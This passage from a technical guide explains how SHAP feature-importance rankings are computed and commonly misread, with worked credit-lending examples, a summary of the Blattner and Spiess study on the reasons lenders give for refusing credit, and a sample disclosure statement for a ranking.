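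For causal versions, the main obstacle is often a lack of causal knowledge rather than computing time. Knowing the causal order reduces the computation. If 20 features form a single causal chain, asymmetric values need only one order and 21 coalitions, but the analyst must be able to justify every link in the chain. Grouping features reduces both the computation and the causal knowledge required. The gene study, for example, treats all the genetic data as one feature, so it needs only that feature's place in the order.

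The newest evidence therefore supports the Bank staff's view for large, ungrouped datasets, but not for small datasets or those an analyst can reduce to a few groups.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | The library's Impute masker | Whether the covariance estimates are stable |
| Up to about 14 features | A regression for each coalition, of a type similar to the model | The score on test rows, compared with assuming independence |
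| Dozens of numeric features | Gaussian or copula method with sampled coalitions | Whether the two methods give the same order |
| Many categorical features | Regressions that accept categories | Whether rare categories have enough rows |
| 100 features or more | Groups treated as single features | Whether another clustering changes the order |
| Columns that determine each other | RelShap, or one group for those columns | Whether each rule is true outside the dataset |
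| Known order of causes | Asymmetric values | Whether the reverse order changes the ranking |
| Known causal graph | Causal Shapley values | Whether any features share an unmeasured cause |
| No causal knowledge | Ordinary conditional values or groups | Whether readers might take the ranking as causal |

More than one row can apply. For example, if a dataset has 300 features and a known causal order, an analyst can group the features and then compute asymmetric Shapley values for the groups, as long as no group contains both a cause and its effect.

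## How readers of a ranking are misled and what to tell them

An importance ranking describes one model's predictions for one set of rows, but readers often want to know what causes an outcome, whether a model discriminates, or what a refused applicant should change. Even correctly computed SHAP values can mislead readers on these questions, including those with technical training. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using the SHAP library and another explanation tool, and surveyed 197. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

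### Treating a high rank as a cause

Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed how business researchers use SHAP and LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it. They surveyed more than 700 papers that cited either method and found 150 that used one to explain a model. Of these 150, 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. Most of the 150 appeared in journals the review classed as top.

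One of the papers claimed that SHAP showed which smartphone features customers prefer. Another claimed to show what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and advised managers to plan services around those findings. A third recommended a machine-learning model with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS", the standard regression method for estimating how one variable changes with another.

A feature can rank first without causing the outcome the model predicts. Suppose a phone company's model predicts which customers will leave, and the number of calls to customer service ranks first. Unhappy customers may call more often before they leave. In that case, the ranking would be correct about the model, but making it harder to call would not keep those customers.

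Ragodos and colleagues also tested SHAP on simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features. Even when the features were independent and the model was accurate, the SHAP values often failed to match the true effects, sometimes even in sign. The mismatch comes from the formula for linear models, in which a SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. The independence assumption can't be the cause, because it was true of the data.

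Suppose each extra hour of battery life adds 2 points to a phone's rating, and the average battery lasts 10 hours. A phone with an 8-hour battery gets a SHAP value of 2 × (8 − 10) = −4. A researcher who reads the minus sign as the direction of the effect would conclude that battery life lowers ratings. Sarpong and Commey list a related mistake from published papers, the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its SHAP value. Here, one more hour would raise the rating by 2 points, not lower it by 4.

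Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean, which gives the correct effect of 2 in this example. The division is less reliable when the feature's value is close to the mean, because a small error in the SHAP value then produces a large error in the estimated effect. Averaging explanations over several accurate models also helped, but neither remedy solved the problem completely. The researchers recommend using SHAP to suggest hypotheses and then testing them by other methods.

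An importance ranking has no signs, so it can't support any claim about direction.

### Treating a low rank as proof that a factor doesn't matter

A feature ranks low if it varies little in the rows explained. If every hotel in a dataset has clean rooms, cleanliness will have almost no importance in the ranking, although guests would care a great deal about a dirty room.

A factor can also rank low because the data records it in several columns. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, give an example from lending. A traditional credit model might use one feature for missed mortgage payments, while a machine-learning model uses separate features for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. SHAP then splits the credit among the three, so each can rank low even if together they matter a great deal.

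#### Deleting the features at the bottom

Removing low-ranked features can work well. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) used SHAP to select 10 features from the Lending Club loan data, cutting the number of features by 88.5%. Simpler models trained on those 10 features performed about as well as an XGBoost model trained on the full set. This supports using SHAP to find a shortlist, but the evidence that the shortlist was good enough came from retraining the models and comparing their performance.

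The ranking alone can point to the wrong feature, as the earlier model with one factor in two columns shows. The outcome is 0.6·x1 + 0.6·x2 + x3 plus random noise with a variance of 1, and the correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.9. Both the marginal and the conditional ranking put x3 first. The best linear models for different sets of features have these errors:

| Features kept | Mean squared error |
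|---|---|
| All three | 1.00 |
| x3 only | 2.37 |
| x1 only | 2.07 |
| x1 and x3 | 1.07 |
| x1 and x2 | 2.00 |

An analyst who could keep only one feature would do better with x1 than with the top-ranked x3, because x1 also carries most of the information in x2. Deleting x2 alone raises the error by only 0.07, but deleting both lower-ranked features, x1 and x2, raises it by 1.37, more than deleting x3 does. It is therefore safer to remove features one at a time and retrain the model after each removal.

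### Treating a zero for a protected attribute as proof of fairness

US lenders generally may not use race, sex or other protected characteristics in their underwriting models, so these attributes have a marginal SHAP value of zero or don't appear in the ranking. This shows that the model doesn't use them directly, but other features can carry the same information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices.

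In a census experiment by Frye and colleagues, the marginal value for sex fell to zero while nearly all the predictions stayed the same. A developer can also deliberately hide discrimination by exploiting off-distribution points, and Sarpong and Commey cite research in which this worked against Kernel SHAP.

A more direct check is to compare approval rates and errors between groups of applicants. If there is a disparity, a SHAP-style ranking of its sources may still not show how to reduce it. Blattner and Spiess tested companies' recommendations to drop a few features that contributed most to disparities. Dropping them made the models' predictions considerably less accurate and did not significantly improve fairness, perhaps partly because a retrained model can often recover the information in a dropped feature from related ones. Automated methods that included fairness as a goal during training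 offered better trade-offs.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) reports that a federal rule in force since 21 July 2026 removed "disparate impact" from the main regulation on equal access to credit. The term refers to neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. The law firm says it is unclear whether courts will accept the change. Either way, a zero in a SHAP ranking can't show that a model affects groups equally.

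### The reasons a lender must give for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require US lenders to tell people the principal reasons for refusing them credit. As Blattner and Spiess explain, the rules discourage giving more than four reasons and don't prescribe a method for finding them. A lender using a complex model usually has to identify the features behind the decision, then translate them into standard phrases an applicant can understand.

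The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues the equal-credit regulation, published two circulars on how this applies to complex models. According to Blattner and Spiess, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of the methods they use to produce the reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to rely on the agency's sample checklist if the reasons on it don't accurately describe why they refused an applicant.

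The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars were policy statements, so withdrawing them didn't repeal the laws that require lenders to give reasons. None of the three changes that Greenberg Traurig lists in the 2026 rule concerns the notices that give those reasons.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has issued a framework for supervising AI. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a complaint from the advocacy group Better Markets that the framework doesn't address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that a Colorado law taking effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse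 them a loan, and to let them correct mistakes. Applicants could use that data to find errors, but it wouldn't show them which inputs mattered to the decision.

#### Why an importance ranking can't supply the reasons

An importance ranking averages over many people, so it would give every refused applicant the same reasons. A lender needs the SHAP values for the individual application, with their signs. Suppose a model predicts the risk of default, and one refused applicant has these SHAP values in log-odds:

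| Feature | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Income | −1.1 |
| Late payments | +0.9 |
| Card balances | +0.6 |
| Short credit history | +0.4 |
| Recent applications | +0.3 |

Income has the largest absolute value, but it lowered the predicted risk. A notice that ranked features by absolute value would give income as the main reason for the refusal, even though it helped the applicant most. The notice should instead list the four features with positive values, starting with late payments.

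The background dataset can also change the reasons given for a refusal. Blattner and Spiess note that official guidance allows lenders to compare a refused applicant with the average applicant, or with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose the applicant earns $50,000, the average applicant earns $45,000, and people who just passed earn $60,000 on average. In a linear model where higher income lowers the predicted risk, income counts in the applicant's favour in the first comparison and against them in the second. Both SHAP values would be correct for their background data, so the lender needs to choose the comparison group before looking at the results.

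### How well SHAP found the reasons in a large test

A study by Blattner and Spiess is strong evidence that SHAP can identify useful reasons when a model has many related features, which some critics dispute. They carried it out with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, using US credit records from 2009 to 2017. They tested simple models with few features and complex ones with hundreds, and counted an applicant as refused if the predicted risk of default was above 10%.

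Five technology companies used their own tools to name four features behind each of 3,000 refusals, and the researchers did the same with four open-source tools. Four of the nine tools chose the features with the largest positive SHAP values, which the study calls "raw" SHAP values. Two ranked features by absolute SHAP values, and three used LIME.

#### Finding similar applicants

The first test looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse the similar applicants too. The results for the complex models were:

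| How the four features were chosen | Similar applicants accepted |
|---|---|
| Raw SHAP values | 4% |
| Absolute SHAP values | About 19% |
| LIME | 28% |
| At random | 33% |

The figure for absolute values follows from the study's averages for all six SHAP tools and for the four that used raw values. Both groups of tools used SHAP, so the gap between 4% and 19% shows how much the sign matters. The open-source tools did about as well as the commercial ones.

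The advantage was smaller for logistic regression, a simple model, which accepted 9% of similar applicants with raw SHAP values and 27% with random features.

#### Changing the four features

The second test changed the four features each tool had chosen, generally in the applicant's favour, and recalculated the risk. On the complex models, changing the features chosen by any of the raw SHAP tools lowered the predicted risk more than changing random features did, and more than changing the features most closely correlated with those four. SHAP could therefore distinguish the features that these models relied on from related ones.

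But the changes were rarely enough to win approval. The best tool got 15% of the refused applicants accepted on the complex models, compared with 2% for random features. On models the companies had built themselves, the figure ranged from 11% to 38%. Readers would usually be wrong to assume that improving the top features will reverse a decision.

The changes had less effect because many applicants were far above the 10% threshold and the test didn't allow values beyond those in the data. Each feature also has only a small effect in a model with hundreds of them.

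Correlation explains why the same four features could do so well in the first test but have so little effect in the second. Suppose a model spreads the effect of missed payments equally over ten nearly identical columns. Two applicants who match on four of them will almost certainly match on the other six, so the model will treat their missed payments alike. But changing four columns produces only 40% of the effect of changing all ten. The first test is closer to what conditional SHAP measures, and the second is closer to what marginal SHAP measures. The study didn't compare the two value functions, so it doesn't show which is better for choosing reasons.

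#### Agreement between tools

On the complex models, two raw SHAP tools listed an average of 1.8 features in common out of four. When the researchers sorted the features into 14 broader categories, such as loan balance or credit limit, agreement rose to 2.25. Some of this increase is automatic, because having fewer categories makes chance agreement more likely. Agreement between the LIME tools also rose, from 0.3 to 1.5, although they performed much worse in the other tests. Still, the features that different raw SHAP tools listed were more closely correlated than random pairs, so their lists differed partly because the tools picked different columns from groups of similar ones.

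The reasons also depended on the model. Raw SHAP named four features per applicant for each model, but on average only about 1.2 of them were the same for the XGBoost model and the neural network, although the two were similarly accurate. Each set of reasons could be correct for its own model, but neither is simply a fact about the applicant.

#### What the study leaves open

The companies couldn't see the names of some features, so the study didn't test the step from features to the phrases on a notice. The true reasons were also unknown, as they usually are with real models, so the results can't show that the four features were the most important ones, only that some tools did better than others and better than chance.

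In tests on credit data, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) and Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that even the top feature for one person is often uncertain. A lender that recalculates SHAP values with a new sample of background rows each time could therefore give the same person different reasons. Using a larger, fixed set of rows would prevent this if the other settings also stay the same.

### Telling applicants what to change

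Refused applicants often want to know how to get approved, but they may not learn this from the reasons for their refusal. In a separate task, Blattner and Spiess asked companies to find changes, preferably no more than four per person, that could get an applicant approved within a year.

| Model | Average number of changes | Applicants approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
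| XGBoost | 62 | 36% |
| Neural network | 137 | 27% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because at least a quarter of the proposed changes for each model were larger than any one-year change in the data. For about a third of the applicants, the proposed changes shared no feature with the four reasons for the refusal.

Real changes also affect several features at once. If someone pays down a credit card, their balance falls, and so do their average and maximum use of credit. If they take out a personal loan to do it, their other debts rise. The study's test of four features did not account for these links, so it could underestimate or overestimate what an applicant would gain.

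A notice can still be useful if it groups related features under one reason, such as "missed mortgage payments", and doesn't suggest that fixing that problem will lead to approval. To advise applicants on what to change, the lender needs to run the model on the proposed changes, as described earlier.

### A statement to accompany a ranking

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting SHAP values and similar explanations. It includes the model output, the feature definitions, the background data, the value function and the known problems that apply. In their sample entry for a credit model, they describe a TreeSHAP calculation with 1,000 background rows as exact, with "no sampling error", although a different 1,000 rows would give slightly different values. A ranking should also come with the number of rows explained and the results of retraining the model.

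The following statement covers these points for an imaginary credit model. All its details and figures are invented.

> This ranking orders the inputs of our credit model by their mean absolute SHAP value over 5,000 applications from 2026. The SHAP values explain the model's predicted log-odds of default. We calculated marginal SHAP values with TreeExplainer's "interventional" setting in shap 0.52.0. This method fills in unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, so it includes some unrealistic combinations of values. A conditional ranking had the same top three but moved length of employment from ninth to fifth. We compared each application with 1,000 others, drawn at random from all applicants in the training data, and five other samples of 1,000 gave the same top five. We combined three measures of late mortgage payments into one group because their correlations were above 0.8, and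 added their SHAP values for each application before taking the absolute value. Ranked separately, none of the three was in the top five. We also retrained the model 20 times on different samples of the training data. Late mortgage payments ranked first every time, but income and debt-to-income ratio changed places in 7 of the 20 models, so readers should treat them as tied. The ranking does not show what causes people to default, and a low rank does not mean that a factor is unimportant or that we could remove it safely. The model does not use race or sex, but other inputs may be related to them, so the ranking is not evidence of equal treatment. The ranking also does not give the reasons for any individual refusal, and improving a highly ranked input may not change a decision.
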